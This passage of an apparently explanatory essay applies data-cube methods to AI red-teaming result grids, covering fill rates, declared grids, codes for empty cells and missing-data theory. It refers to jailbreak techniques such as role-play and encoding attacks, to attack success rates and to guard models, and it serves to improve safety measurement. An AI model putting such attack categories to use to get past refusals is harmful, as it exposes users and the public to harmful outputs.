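# Empty cells in AI safety evaluation grids: what data-cube practice teaches about slicing and averaging sparse test results

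## Data cubes and grids of AI safety results

A data cube is a table of values indexed by several dimensions, with totals or averages over any subset of them. A retailer might store its sales by product, month and shop, then look up the figure for one product in one shop last May or for all products in all shops. Exploring such tables interactively is called online analytical processing (OLAP). The practice dates from the 1990s and is still in everyday use. *TwinBI* (2026), a paper about AI assistants for business dashboards, notes that many business-intelligence platforms rely on it.

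Safety testing of AI models produces data of the same shape. Testers try to get harmful responses out of several models, on several kinds of harm, in more than one language, sometimes asking plainly and sometimes using a technique meant to get past the model's refusals. Each result belongs to one combination of model, harm, language and technique, so testers can naturally arrange the results as a grid, then slice, total and average it as a retailer would. But they never test most of the combinations. A retailer's cube also has blanks, often far more blanks than numbers, and retailers accept them. Whether safety testers can do the same depends on the assumptions about blanks built into the retailer's methods.

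### The cube operator

Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues, database researchers mostly at Microsoft, gave the classic description of the data cube in *Data Cube* (1997). They wanted to add a single command to SQL, the standard language for querying databases, that would produce every total an analyst might ask for. Their running example is car sales, with model, year and colour as the three dimensions. The measure, or the quantity that fills the table, is the number of cars sold. A cell is one value from each dimension together with the number for that combination, such as the 50 black Chevys sold in 1994.

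| Model | Colour | 1994 | 1995 | ALL years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevy | black | 50 | 85 | 135 |
| Chevy | white | 40 | 115 | 155 |
| Chevy | ALL | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| Ford | black | 50 | 85 | 135 |
| Ford | white | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Ford | ALL | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| ALL | black | 100 | 170 | 270 |
| ALL | white | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| ALL | ALL | 150 | 360 | 510 |

They use the word ALL in place of a particular value in a column, so that totals fit into the same table as the details. "Chevy, 1994, ALL" is the entry for Chevys of any colour in 1994, and "ALL, ALL, ALL" is the grand total of 510. For each dimension the analyst either keeps the separate values or replaces them with ALL, so N dimensions give 2^N ways of grouping the data. One of these is the base level, where every dimension is specified, and the rest are totals. Without the new command, an analyst with six dimensions had to write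 64 separate groupings and join them together.

Counting the entries is easy. Each dimension gains one extra value, so if the dimensions have C₁, C₂, …, C_N values, the finished cube has

(C₁ + 1) × (C₂ + 1) × … × (C_N + 1)

entries. The car table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 base-level cells and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 entries, nineteen of which are totals. Another version of the example, with two models, three years and three colours, goes from 18 to 48. Gray and colleagues expected the totals to add only a little to the size, because they had in mind dimensions with tens or hundreds of values. With short dimensions the totals easily outnumber the data.

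Analysts move around a cube by slicing, dicing, rolling up and drilling down. Slicing fixes one dimension at a single value. For example, fixing the model at Chevy leaves the top three rows of the table. Dicing selects certain values on several dimensions. In the larger example, selecting two of the three years and two of the three colours keeps 8 of the 18 cells. Rolling up combines detailed cells into a coarser summary, as when 50 black and 40 white Chevys become 90 Chevys for 1994, then 290 for both years. Drilling down reverses this. An analyst can go from Ford's total of 220 to the 60 cars for 1994, and then to the 10 white ones, a weak spot that the total doesn't show.

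A dimension can also have levels. In one of the paper's illustrations, a San Francisco sales office belongs to a Northern California district, which belongs to a western region, which belongs to the United States. ALL is then the top level, and database researchers still use it that way. The sales cube in *Semantics and Multi-Query Optimization Algorithms for the Analyze Operator* (2026) has five dimensions, each with "All" as its coarsest level.

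Two more details of the 1997 design matter for safety data. One concerns which summaries an analyst can build from other summaries. Sums and counts are easy, since the total for Chevy is the sum of its yearly totals. Averages are harder: nobody can recover an overall average from a column of averages without knowing how many items went into each. So for an average the database has to carry two numbers per cell, the sum and the count, and divide only at the end. (For a median no fixed number of figures per cell is enough.)

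Gray and colleagues also distinguish ALL, which marks a total, from NULL, SQL's mark for a missing value. ALL stands for the set of values over which the database computed the total, so in the model column it means Chevy and Ford. Because they expect database veterans to dread another special value, they offer a simpler version that reuses NULL for totals and adds a true-or-false column to tell totals from missing values. Where many combinations have no data, they advise storing only the cells that have some, so that the empty ones take up no space.

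### Putting safety results in the same form

Red-teaming means probing an AI system for undesirable behaviour by trying to provoke it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the term broadly to include both adversarial testing and jailbreaking, and observe that red-teaming used to produce examples of what can go wrong but now increasingly produces numbers. A safety benchmark is more standardised, with the same test prompts and scoring rule for every model so that readers can compare the results.

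Two of the grid's dimensions, hazard and attack type, are easily confused in everyday speech. A hazard is the kind of harm a test prompt seeks, such as violent crime or privacy violation. An attack type is the kind of technique a tester uses to get past the model's refusals, such as role-play or encoding. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as independent. A tester can combine any attack type with any hazard, so a grid suits the results because every pairing is a meaningful cell. The attack types should also include "none", because the benchmark sends each test prompt to the model both unaltered and altered by an attack, and the unaltered version provides the baseline for judging the other.

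The measure that fills the cells is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts in a cell that drew an unsafe response:

attack success rate = unsafe responses ÷ responses evaluated

Maple and colleagues call the same fraction the baseline unsafe-response rate when there is no attack. If "none" is one of the attack types, a single measure covers both. They add that a tester can aggregate the rate by attack, attack category, hazard, system or original prompt. These are all roll-ups, though they don't use that term. The rate is an average of ones and zeros, so the rule about averages applies, and each cell should hold both the number of tests and the number of unsafe responses.

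Chouldechova and colleagues use the term "judge" for the person, crude text-matching rule or AI model that decides which responses are unsafe. When there are thousands of responses, the judge is usually a model. The MLCommons benchmark uses several models in stages. They check for a refusal, decode any disguised text, score how far the response treats the harm as acceptable and how much practical help it gives, and then apply a rule to classify the response as violating or non-violating.

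A rate of this kind is less straightforward than a count of cars. Chouldechova and colleagues show that it depends heavily on how the tester combines repeated attempts. If a prompt draws an unsafe response one time in a hundred, a single attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the tester makes 392 attempts, as one published study in effect did, and counts the prompt as a success if any attempt works, the chance is 98% for the same model and prompt. So a grid needs one stated rule for combining attempts in all its cells before anybody adds them up.

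The following grid is an example with invented numbers. It covers two models, two hazards, two languages and two attack types. Each entry gives the number of unsafe responses out of the number of tests.

| Model | Hazard | English, none | English, role-play | French, none | French, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | violent crime | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 | empty |
| A | privacy | 4 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 5 of 50 | empty |
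| B | violent crime | 1 of 50 | 14 of 50 | empty | empty |
| B | privacy | 6 of 50 | 10 of 50 | empty | empty |

The grid has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 base-level cells, ten of them filled. Adding an ALL value to every dimension gives the cube 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 entries, so a reader could ask for 65 different totals from ten results. In the first row, the first cell is zero because Model A gave no unsafe response to fifty plain English prompts about violent crime, whereas the last cell is empty because there is no result for French prompts with role-play.

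Published grids have gaps of this sort. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists text-based safety tests in English, French and Chinese but jailbreak tests only in English, so the cells for jailbreaks in French and Chinese are empty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) has a table of safety scores that covers models from eight companies, but the columns for GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max are marked "Model not evaluated" instead of having scores.

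### An early attempt with machine-learning results

The idea of exploring a model's results as a data cube goes back to at least 2016, when Kahng, Fang and Chau proposed a framework called MLCube and an accompanying visual tool in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Results using Data Cube Analysis*. They argued that engineers need a level of detail between a model's overall accuracy, which is too coarse to explain anything, and single examples, which are too many to read.

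MLCube lets the engineer define a subset of the data by any condition that a database query can express, using the raw data, features computed from it, the correct labels, or a combination of these. One example selects advertisements whose title contains "car", whose title is similar enough to the user's search, and which the user clicked. For each subset, the framework computes a model's accuracy, the difference in accuracy between two models, the number of examples, and the share of positive examples (here, clicked ads). By default, it builds subsets from all dimensions with a modest number of categories, cuts selected numerical dimensions into ranges, and combines at most four dimensions at a time to keep the computation manageable. Clicking on a subset drills down into it and updates every other figure on the screen to match.

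The worked scenario uses a public log of search advertisements. An imaginary engineer, Jane, sees that a model does distinctly worse on users in age group 0 than on any other age group. She finds that an earlier processing step had written 0 wherever the user's age was missing, and that the model had been treating the 0 as a number. The example shows why slicing is useful and how a blank can be mistaken for a zero.

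Kahng and colleagues give less guidance on small subsets. Their tool displays the number of examples in each subset, and where two conditions cross it draws a circle whose size grows with that number. They advise that engineers "may ignore subsets with very small number of instances", but they set no minimum size, give no margin of error and do not discuss what to do with a combination that has no examples. In their screenshot, the ads with the longest titles show an accuracy of 0.667 for one model and 0.889 for the other. Six right out of nine and eight right out of nine would produce those figures. It is hard to tell whether the subset was that small, but the gap of 22 percentage points could reflect a difference of only two ads.

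The advice to ignore small subsets is mostly reasonable for an advertising log. The log records what users did, so a combination with few examples is probably also rare in use, and a model that handles it badly does little damage overall. But in red-team data, the tester decides how many prompts go into each cell, so a cell with three prompts may correspond to something that users or attackers do every day.

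### What a blank means

In a sales cube, an empty cell usually means that nothing was sold. If Ford had sold no white cars in 1994, the sales table would have no row for that combination. Every total that covers it would still be right, because the missing number is known to be zero. The grand total, for example, would be 500 instead of 510.

An empty cell in a safety grid means that nobody ran those tests, so the missing rate could be anything. In the constructed grid above, the ten filled cells add up to 61 unsafe responses in 500 tests, or 12.2%. If the tester had also run fifty prompts in each of the six empty cells, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 7.6%, if none of the new responses were unsafe, to 45.1%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the 12.2% by itself doesn't narrow the range, and none of the 500 tests was an attack in French.

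Retailers have a version of this problem too, which weakens the contrast somewhat. Packt's *Factless Fact Tables* explains that a sales table has rows only for products that sold, because rows of zeros for everything else would make it enormous. It therefore cannot show which products were on promotion and failed to sell. The Kimball Group, a data-warehousing consultancy, describes a second table, called a coverage table, that lists every event that might have happened. Subtracting the events that did happen leaves those that didn't. A safety tester could likewise list the possible tests and subtract those that took place. The retailer would then know which products did not sell, but the tester would know only which tests had not been run, and not what their results would be.

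Much of cube practice doesn't depend on what a blank means. Naming the dimensions, fixing the base level, counting the cells, and keeping a sum and a count for each cell work as well for unsafe responses as for cars. Cube practice is doubtful where the analyst treats a blank as harmless. Storing only the filled cells is the obvious example, since it discards the evidence that a gap exists. The ALL value is another. Model B's total over all languages is 31 unsafe responses in 200 tests, but every test was in English, so the entry labelled ALL covers only one language. Rolling up is arithmetically sound if the analyst keeps the counts, but the result is weighted towards the cells the tester chose to fill, and blanks, which the database handles as null values, drop out of the average.

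Empty cells also limit drilling down. An analyst who distrusts a sales total can always look at the detailed figures behind it, but someone who drills down from Model B's total to see how it behaves in French will find only four empty cells.

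## Defining the grid and counting its empty cells

Model B's four empty French cells are visible only because the tester tried Model A in French. If the tester had skipped French and built the table from the results, the table would have no French columns, and a reader would have no reason to think a language was missing. A table built this way can reveal a combination that nobody tried, but not a language, hazard or attack type that nobody tried at all. So the first task, before looking at any results, is to write down the intended grid's dimensions, every value on each dimension, and which combinations to leave out and why.

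A retailer can draw up a coverage table from its own lists of products and shops, but safety testers have no such lists and have to take theirs from sources other than their own test records. Languages could come from the countries where the model is available, hazards from the developer's usage policy, and attack types from a published taxonomy such as the one MLCommons uses. People keep inventing new types of attack, so that list will never be complete, and the grid also needs a date.

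### The denominator

The fill rate is the share of cells, at a stated level, that hold at least one usable result:

fill rate = filled cells ÷ cells in the declared grid

The test records settle the top of this fraction, but the bottom depends on what the tester decided to list. The constructed grid in the previous section has ten filled cells out of 16. With a different list of languages, the same testing gives a different fill rate:

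| Languages in the declared grid (constructed example) | Cells | Filled | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| English and French | 16 | 10 | 62.5% |
| English, French and Hindi | 24 | 10 | 41.7% |

The English-only grid looks the best of the three, but it contains the least information because it leaves out the two French results. In the extreme case, a tester takes the list of languages from the test log and then reports the share of those languages with at least one test. That share is always 100%, because the log lists only languages that were tested. Likewise, a tester who tries two attack types and lists only those two has covered every attack type in the grid.

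In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues observed that earlier benchmarks were collections of datasets, each with a standard task and usually accuracy as the measure. For their own benchmark, HELM, they first drew up a taxonomy of metrics and of scenarios, where a scenario is a combination of task, subject domain and language. They then chose which metrics and scenarios to implement. Because the taxonomy came first, a reader can see what they left out, most obviously every language except English.

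A more recent proposal for outside evaluation of AI systems, *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), also fixes the denominator in advance, using a matrix of risks at different developmental stages. The paper argues for starting from the matrix because evaluators who organise their work by testing method can run every planned test and still leave whole developmental profiles unassessed. It defines coverage as the share of cells that have an assigned test instrument, a baseline and a threshold for escalating a problem. This is useful for planning, but it isn't a fill rate, because a grid could be fully covered before anyone has run a test.

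### How finely to divide the grid

The tester also has to choose how detailed the grid should be, and coarser categories usually raise the fill rate without any new tests. Suppose the tester in the constructed example drops attack type and asks only whether each model has some result for each hazard in each language. The grid now has eight cells, six of them filled, so the fill rate rises from 62.5% to 75%. If the tester drops language instead, all eight cells are filled, even though nobody has run a role-play test in French.

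Rolling up over a whole dimension can never lower the fill rate. Every coarse cell combines the same number of detailed cells, and it counts as filled if any one of them is. (Merging categories into groups of unequal size can occasionally lower it, if the full cells all end up in one large group.)

Published results are often coarse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for organising public test results and criticises the usual habit of recording each result as a model, a benchmark name and a score. Most benchmarks have parts, such as the algebra and geometry sections of a mathematics benchmark or the risk categories of a safety suite. The system therefore traces each score through five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the single benchmark, a split within it, and the metric. On a grid that stops at the single benchmark,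 a model's cell would count as filled whether the model had a score for one risk category or for all of them.

No single level of detail is right for every grid. A grid that treats every prompt as its own category would be almost entirely empty and useless. Even a moderately detailed grid with 12 hazards, 10 languages and 20 attack types has 2,400 cells for each model, which requires 120,000 responses at 50 prompts per cell. A reasonable rule is to make the grid as fine as the claims the tester wants to make. A tester who wants to claim that a model resists attacks in French needs language and attack type as separate dimensions. Testers should report the level of detail next to the fill rate and keep it the same from one release to the next, because otherwise a rise in the fill rate may come only from relabelling.

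### How full real grids are

Before testing, Liang and colleagues measured how full their grid was. They searched earlier publications for results on 30 prominent language models and 16 core scenarios, a grid of 480 cells. On average, a model had results on 17.9% of the scenarios. Several models had no public results, and the original papers for two major models, T5 and one from Anthropic, had no test dataset in common. The team then ran the tests themselves and raised the average to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models account for the other 4.0%.

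The two percentages are not quite comparable. For the earlier one, the team accepted any published result, however the testers had obtained it, but for the later one they tested all the models under the same conditions. The real improvement was therefore larger than the difference between the percentages. The earlier developers had never agreed to cover these 16 scenarios, so 17.9% is a fair description of how patchy the evidence was, but not a reason to fault any one of them.

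HELM has a third dimension, the metric. The team measured 98 of the 112 pairs of core scenario and metric, or 87.5%. If the gaps in the two grids are unrelated, an English-only grid of model by scenario by metric would be about 84% full.

This density was expensive but feasible. The whole project, including 26 further scenarios, took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones.

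Some grids are compiled from existing results, and nobody set out to fill them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, to study whether a single general ability explains them. Of the 546 cells, 246 (45.1%) have a score, although the paper gives the figure as 42%. Coverage varies widely by benchmark. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has scores for 30 of the models, but IFEval, a test of following instructions, has scores for only four.

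Krakauer describes the gaps as "structured rather than random", and puts them down to dates. Models from before 2023 lack scores on benchmarks that did not yet exist, while models from after 2024 often lack scores on older ones that developers no longer routinely report. The counts bear this out. Nineteen of the 39 models have scores on all five benchmarks in a core set that includes MMLU. MMLU has the best coverage of all, at 30 in 39. If all five had coverage that good and the gaps fell independently, the expected number of models with a complete set would be

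39 × (30 ÷ 39)⁵ ≈ 10.5

The actual number is nearly twice that, so the filled cells bunch together, and so do the empty ones.

For the main analysis, Krakauer keeps only those 19 models and five benchmarks, which leaves no empty cells. This is sensible because the statistics need complete rows, but it removes every model from before 2023, and a reader who saw only the smaller table wouldn't know that the larger one was more than half empty.

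Fill rates tend to be lower still in larger collections. The score matrix in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, is 23.3% full. *Evaluation Cards* covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which makes 3,693,160 possible pairs. It has 101,843 results, but many pairs have more than one, so the results cover only 49,865 distinct pairs, or about 1.35% of the grid. Counting every result as a separate filled cell would overstate the fill rate as 2.8%.

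The same collection shows how much granularity matters. Its 635 benchmarks belong to 62 families. A grid of models by families would have 360,592 cells, and the 49,865 pairs could fill up to 13.8% of them, ten times the rate for single benchmarks. The true figure is lower if any models have results on several benchmarks in the same family.

Many of these results come from a shared public repository, which *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes. In May 2026 the repository listed 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, or more than 50 million pairs. It held roughly 229,000 results, so at most 0.5% of the pairs had a result.

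Some of these cells are empty because of how the repository records models. Its list of most-tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. It also includes "Human", with 545. Every duplicate adds a row of 2,273 cells to the denominator and splits one model's results between two rows. *Evaluation Cards* maps variant names to a single identifier, and gives "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as names that different sources use for the same model. But "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version, and a tester may want to keep versions apart for safety results, since an update can change which requests a model refuses. Cleaning up the names is therefore partly another decision about granularity.

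The tests also concentrate on a few developers. Batzner and colleagues find that, excluding human baselines, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. A reader who sees a well-filled part of this grid could easily assume the rest is just as full.

### Counts of safety and social-impact tests

All these collections include tests of knowledge, coding or mathematics, and their safety tests may be more or less complete than the rest. In developers' own reporting, safety results are less complete. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of an annual index of AI trends, finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but that reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remains sparse. According to AI News, most entries in the index's table of safety and responsible-AI benchmarks are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than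 two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 has a result on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger count, based on 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model. Each report gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven kinds of social impact: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. The seven dimensions come from an earlier taxonomy and apply to every report, so the denominator is 186 × 7 = 1,302 cells.

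| Dimension | Reports with any entry, out of 186 | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 50% |
| Financial costs | 86 | 46% |
| Environmental costs | 77 | 41% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 | 35% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 33% |
| Privacy | 32 | 17% |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 15 | 8% |
| All seven | 429 | 33% |

A third of the cells are filled, and this count is generous, because a sentence saying that the developer checks for bias is enough to fill one. The count is also coarse. "Sensitive content" is a single column, not divided by language or attack type, so a report with one English test of plain requests would fill its cell. A grid as detailed as the constructed one would almost certainly have had a much lower fill rate. However, the study counts publications, and developers may have run tests they didn't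 publish.

Reuel and colleagues also looked at 248 sources published after release, most of them from outside researchers. They report that outside evaluations are far more detailed, with an average score of 2.64 against 0.77 for developers' own. Part of this gap arises because the developers' average includes a zero for each of the 873 missing entries, whereas outside evaluations entered the dataset only if they existed. Based on the paper's counts, the developers' average without those zeros would be around 1.8, which is still lower than the outside average but much closer to it.

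Ten interviews with people at model developers help explain the pattern of gaps. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid publishing environmental figures that would make them look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention partly because it's easier to measure and partly because a toxic chatbot is an obvious risk to a company's reputation. The researchers attribute the gaps in privacy and moderation labour to a lack of reliable methods.

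Difficulty cannot explain every gap, however. Developers used to report environmental impacts fairly consistently, but this reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta published detailed bias results for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned bias only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. Developers can repeat the kinds of tests they have run before, so these gaps look more like choices.

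Outside researchers fill only some of the gaps. The study found 1,388 outside evaluations of sensitive content but none of moderation labour, since only the developer knows whom it employed and on what terms. An outside tester with access to the model could fill most cells of a red-teaming grid. Consistent with this, *Evaluation Cards* finds that only 0.8% of reporting on safety benchmarks comes from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents.

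### Combinations that don't matter

A great many of the empty cells among the 50 million pairs in Every Eval Ever must be harmless. Nobody needs to know how a model built for English legal work does on a Japanese finance test, and a text-only model can't take a test made of images. The fill rate of below 0.5% reflects the pooling of results that people collected for different purposes, and doesn't show that anyone tested badly.

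This is a good objection to fill rates for undeclared grids, but it is weaker against a declared grid, because the tester can remove irrelevant combinations before counting. Suppose that Model B in the constructed example cannot process French, so the tester excludes its four French cells. Ten of the remaining twelve cells are filled, which gives a fill rate of 83.3%. The two empty cells, both for Model A with French role-play, are now much harder to overlook. After the exclusion, the results no longer support any claim about Model B in French.

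A cell can be excluded only if it is irrelevant. If a test is too expensive, the cell is still relevant and still empty. Low demand is a weaker reason for exclusion here than it would be in a shop. If Model B could read French but its developer had no French customers, a person looking for harmful answers could still write to it in French, and might do so because the developer had given French less attention. I would keep such cells in the grid.

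A tester who decides on exclusions after seeing the results can remove any awkward cells, and an outsider can't tell this from an honest judgement about relevance. If a good reason for an exclusion emerges after the results are in, the tester can publish the fill rate with and without that exclusion.

Even with a well-chosen scope, the fill rate counts every cell equally. A tester could fill a hundred easy cells, leave the ten most worrying ones empty, and report a fill rate of 91%. The simplest remedy is to mark the high-priority cells when declaring the grid and report their fill rate separately, which in this case would be zero.

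## Recording why a cell is empty

A high-priority cell might be empty because the money ran out, because the judge couldn't read the responses, or because the developer got a bad result and kept it private. A reader should react differently to each of these, but a fill rate doesn't distinguish them, and an ordinary database stores every kind of missing value as the same NULL.

Official statistics have a better system. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), part of a standard that statistical agencies use to exchange data, has separate codes for data that cannot exist, data that exist but that nobody collected, suppressed data, estimates, and figures that round to zero but are not "real" zeros. For health records, HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) has separate codes for "not applicable", "not performed", "error" and "masked".

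### A set of codes

Seven codes cover most of what happens in a red-team grid:

| Code | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| impossible | The combination cannot exist | Could anyone run this test with unlimited time and money? If not, use this code |
| out of scope | The tester decided to leave it out | Does the declared grid exclude it and give a reason? |
| not run | The tester planned it but has no responses | Did the model return anything? If not, use this code |
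| unusable | Responses exist, but none has a valid label | Could the judge label any of them safe or unsafe? If not, use this code |
| withheld | Somebody has a result and hasn't published it | Can readers see the result? If not, use this code |
| zero unsafe | The judge labelled every response safe | Is the count of unsafe responses 0 out of a stated number? |
| estimated | The number comes from somewhere other than tests in this cell | Can the tester produce the responses behind the number? If not, use this code |

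The tester asks the first six questions in order and stops at the first code that fits. "Estimated" is added to one of the other codes, because a cell with an estimate is still empty for some reason. The denominator of the fill rate excludes impossible and out-of-scope cells. It includes cells that are not run, unusable or withheld, which count as empty even if they have an estimate. A cell with zero unsafe responses counts as filled.

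Impossible cells differ from the other gaps because they have no underlying value. A textbook section on missing data, *2.2 Concepts in incomplete data*, gives the example of a medical trial that measures quality of life. A living patient who skipped the questionnaire has a score that is unknown, but a patient who has died has no score, so estimating one makes little sense. It makes equally little sense to estimate the result of an image-based attack on a model that accepts only text.

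Whether a cell is "not run" or "unusable" depends on whether anything came back. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of medical answers, has dashes in seven GPT-5.2 cells and explains that requests failed on a usage quota, leaving no responses to score. Those cells are "not run", even though the requests were sent. Worse, the benchmark's released score file listed scores from different responses for five other empty GPT-5.2 responses, so the paper's analyses had to go back to the original records.

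Outsiders usually can't tell "withheld" from "not run". When they compile a grid from published reports, they need a label such as "no published result", similar to SDMX's general code for missing values with no stated reason. For "zero unsafe", the tester should write a count such as "0 of 50" instead of "0%", because the weight of a clean result depends on the number of tests, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

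The codes belong in the declared grid, because the results file often has no place for them. In the Every Eval Ever repository of Batzner and colleagues, for example, each record stores one evaluation run, so a test that nobody ran has no record to attach a code to. According to ONS's *Handling missing observed values*, csvcubed, a data-cube tool from Britain's statistics office, accepts a blank value only if a status column explains it. SDMX is less strict. Where its status field is optional, a reader may take a missing status to mean "normal value", which is a poor default for safety results.

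### What blanks and zeros lose

The hypothetical example below uses privacy prompts for one text-only model. The last two columns show what remains if the tester enters a blank, or a 0, in every cell without a positive attack success rate.

| Language, attack type | Record with codes | Stored as blank | Stored as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | zero unsafe (0 of 50) | blank | 0% |
| English, role-play | 10 of 50 | 20% | 20% |
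| English, encoding | withheld | blank | 0% |
| English, image-based | impossible | blank | 0% |
| French, none | not run | blank | 0% |
| French, role-play | not run, estimated at 15% | blank | 0% |
| French, encoding | unusable (50 responses, no valid labels) | blank | 0% |
| Hindi, none | out of scope (model not offered in Hindi) | blank | 0% |

With the codes, two of the six relevant cells are filled, and their rates average 10%. With blanks, only one cell seems to have a result, and the average is 20%. With zeros, all eight cells seem filled, and the average is 2.5%. Without the codes, the tester also can't see that the plain French cell needs fifty prompts, that the French encoding cell needs a better judge, and that the English encoding result has to be requested from whoever holds it.

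A real zero can easily be stored as a blank. If a red team logs only the attacks that worked and then counts the log by cell, a cell with fifty safe responses has no rows, just like a cell with no tests. *2.2 Concepts in incomplete data* describes the same problem in medical questionnaires that ask people to tick each disease they have. An unticked box could be a "no" or a skipped question, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

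### Responses that nobody can score

A single cell can also contain several kinds of outcome, so the tester needs counts as well as a code. *Benchy* (2026) has a suitable summary format. Its example run of 100 test items lists 96 valid results, two invalid outputs and two execution errors. Both kinds of failure have an empty score but count as 0 in the benchmark total. This penalizes the model when a high score is good, but if a tester applied the same rule to attack success rates, where a low score is good, every failure would make the model look safer.

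Safety benchmarks handle these responses differently. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that manage computer networks, leaves invalid outputs out of its safety rates but reports their share separately. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, counts three empty responses as safe refusals and leaves responses with disputed labels out of the unsafe-response rate. Three responses hardly affect the results, but the same rule could affect them more in a larger batch, since an empty response may come from a safety filter or a dropped connection.

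Suppose a cell has 50 responses. The judge can't label ten of them, and five of the other 40 are unsafe. Leaving out the ten gives an attack success rate of 12.5%. Counting them as safe gives 10%, and counting them as unsafe gives 30%. A reader can work out all three figures if the tester publishes the counts.

Gibberish responses are harder to classify. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) sent explicit harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and had native speakers score a sample of the responses for harm and comprehension. In Yoruba, Qwen3 32B had an attack success rate of 1%, but it understood only 8% of the prompts. Each model had 120 scored responses per language, so these rates correspond to about one harmful response and about ten understood prompts. The low attack success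 rate is a fair measure of whether this version helps a Yoruba-speaking attacker, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model would refuse a request it understood. A later version with better Yoruba might behave quite differently.

Discarding the responses that showed no comprehension wouldn't work either, because some of them were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but showed comprehension of only 8%. Anyanwu and colleagues recommend publishing the comprehension rate next to the attack success rate, which seems the safest course.

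### The coverage appendix of HiveTraceGuard-Pro

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) document their unusable results in an appendix to *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. They compare 35 guard models, including their own, on 44 datasets, which gives a grid of 1,540 cells. A guard model is a separate AI model that labels a request or response as safe or unsafe. The only empty cell is the score for a guard called WildGuard on a set of Russian responses from the PolyGuard benchmark, so the fill rate is 99.9% by the usual definition. But another 81 cells are only partly scored, because the guard failed to give a usable verdict on some rows. In the worst of these, 421 of 1,709 rows (24.6%) lack one.

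Oblakov and colleagues drop a row from a guard's denominator when the guard returns no usable verdict. If a guard labels 90 of 100 rows correctly and six wrongly, and returns nonsense for the other four, its accuracy is 90 out of 96, or 93.8%, instead of 90%. Compared with counting each failure as an error, this rule can raise a cell's score but never lower it. Oblakov and colleagues point this out, and they have little to gain from the rule, since their own guard failed on three rows out of 77,643. They also note that a cell with 1,288 of its 1,709 rows scored has the same weight in later averages as a complete one.

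WildGuard has no score in one of the PolyGuard group's four cells, so its group score of 0.8336 is the harmonic mean of the other three. A harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it falls to zero if any value is zero. Recording the missing cell as 0 would therefore make the group score zero. The overall score is a geometric mean of 19 group scores, so it would also be zero, and WildGuard would fall from 20th place to the bottom of the table.

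Omitting the cell is clearly better than storing a zero, since there is no reason to think WildGuard gets everything wrong in Russian. But omission assumes that the missing score would have resembled the other three. If it had been 0.5, the group score would have been about 0.71 and the overall score 0.617 instead of 0.622, and WildGuard would have ranked one place lower. The choice between omission and a plausible guess therefore matters little here, whereas a stored zero would badly distort the scores.

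### Three kinds of missing data

The reason a cell is empty also affects whether the filled cells can represent it. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data. Statisticians now divide these processes into three kinds, which *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, another section of the same textbook, illustrates with a weighing scale.

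Data are missing completely at random if every value has the same chance of being missing, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out. In red-teaming, a server crash might destroy a random tenth of the responses. The tester would have less data, but the remaining responses would still be a fair sample.

Data are "missing at random", a confusing name, if the chance that a value is missing is equal only within groups that the records identify. For example, a weighing scale may fail more often on a soft surface, but this does no harm if somebody recorded the surface. A tester might run every English prompt but only half the French ones, chosen at random. The French results are a fair sample of the French prompts, so the tester can correct for the imbalance by analyzing each language separately.

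Data are missing not at random if, even after accounting for what was recorded, the chance that a value is missing depends on something unrecorded, such as the value itself. The scale might fail more often under heavy objects. In red-teaming, a judge might fail more often on unsafe responses. Maple and colleagues report that encoded or otherwise unusual responses are harder for both trained people and automated judges to assess, and an attack that gets past a model's refusals may well produce such responses.

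In symbols, the chance that a value is missing, given both the seen and the unseen data, simplifies in two of the cases:

- completely at random: P(missing | seen, unseen) = P(missing)
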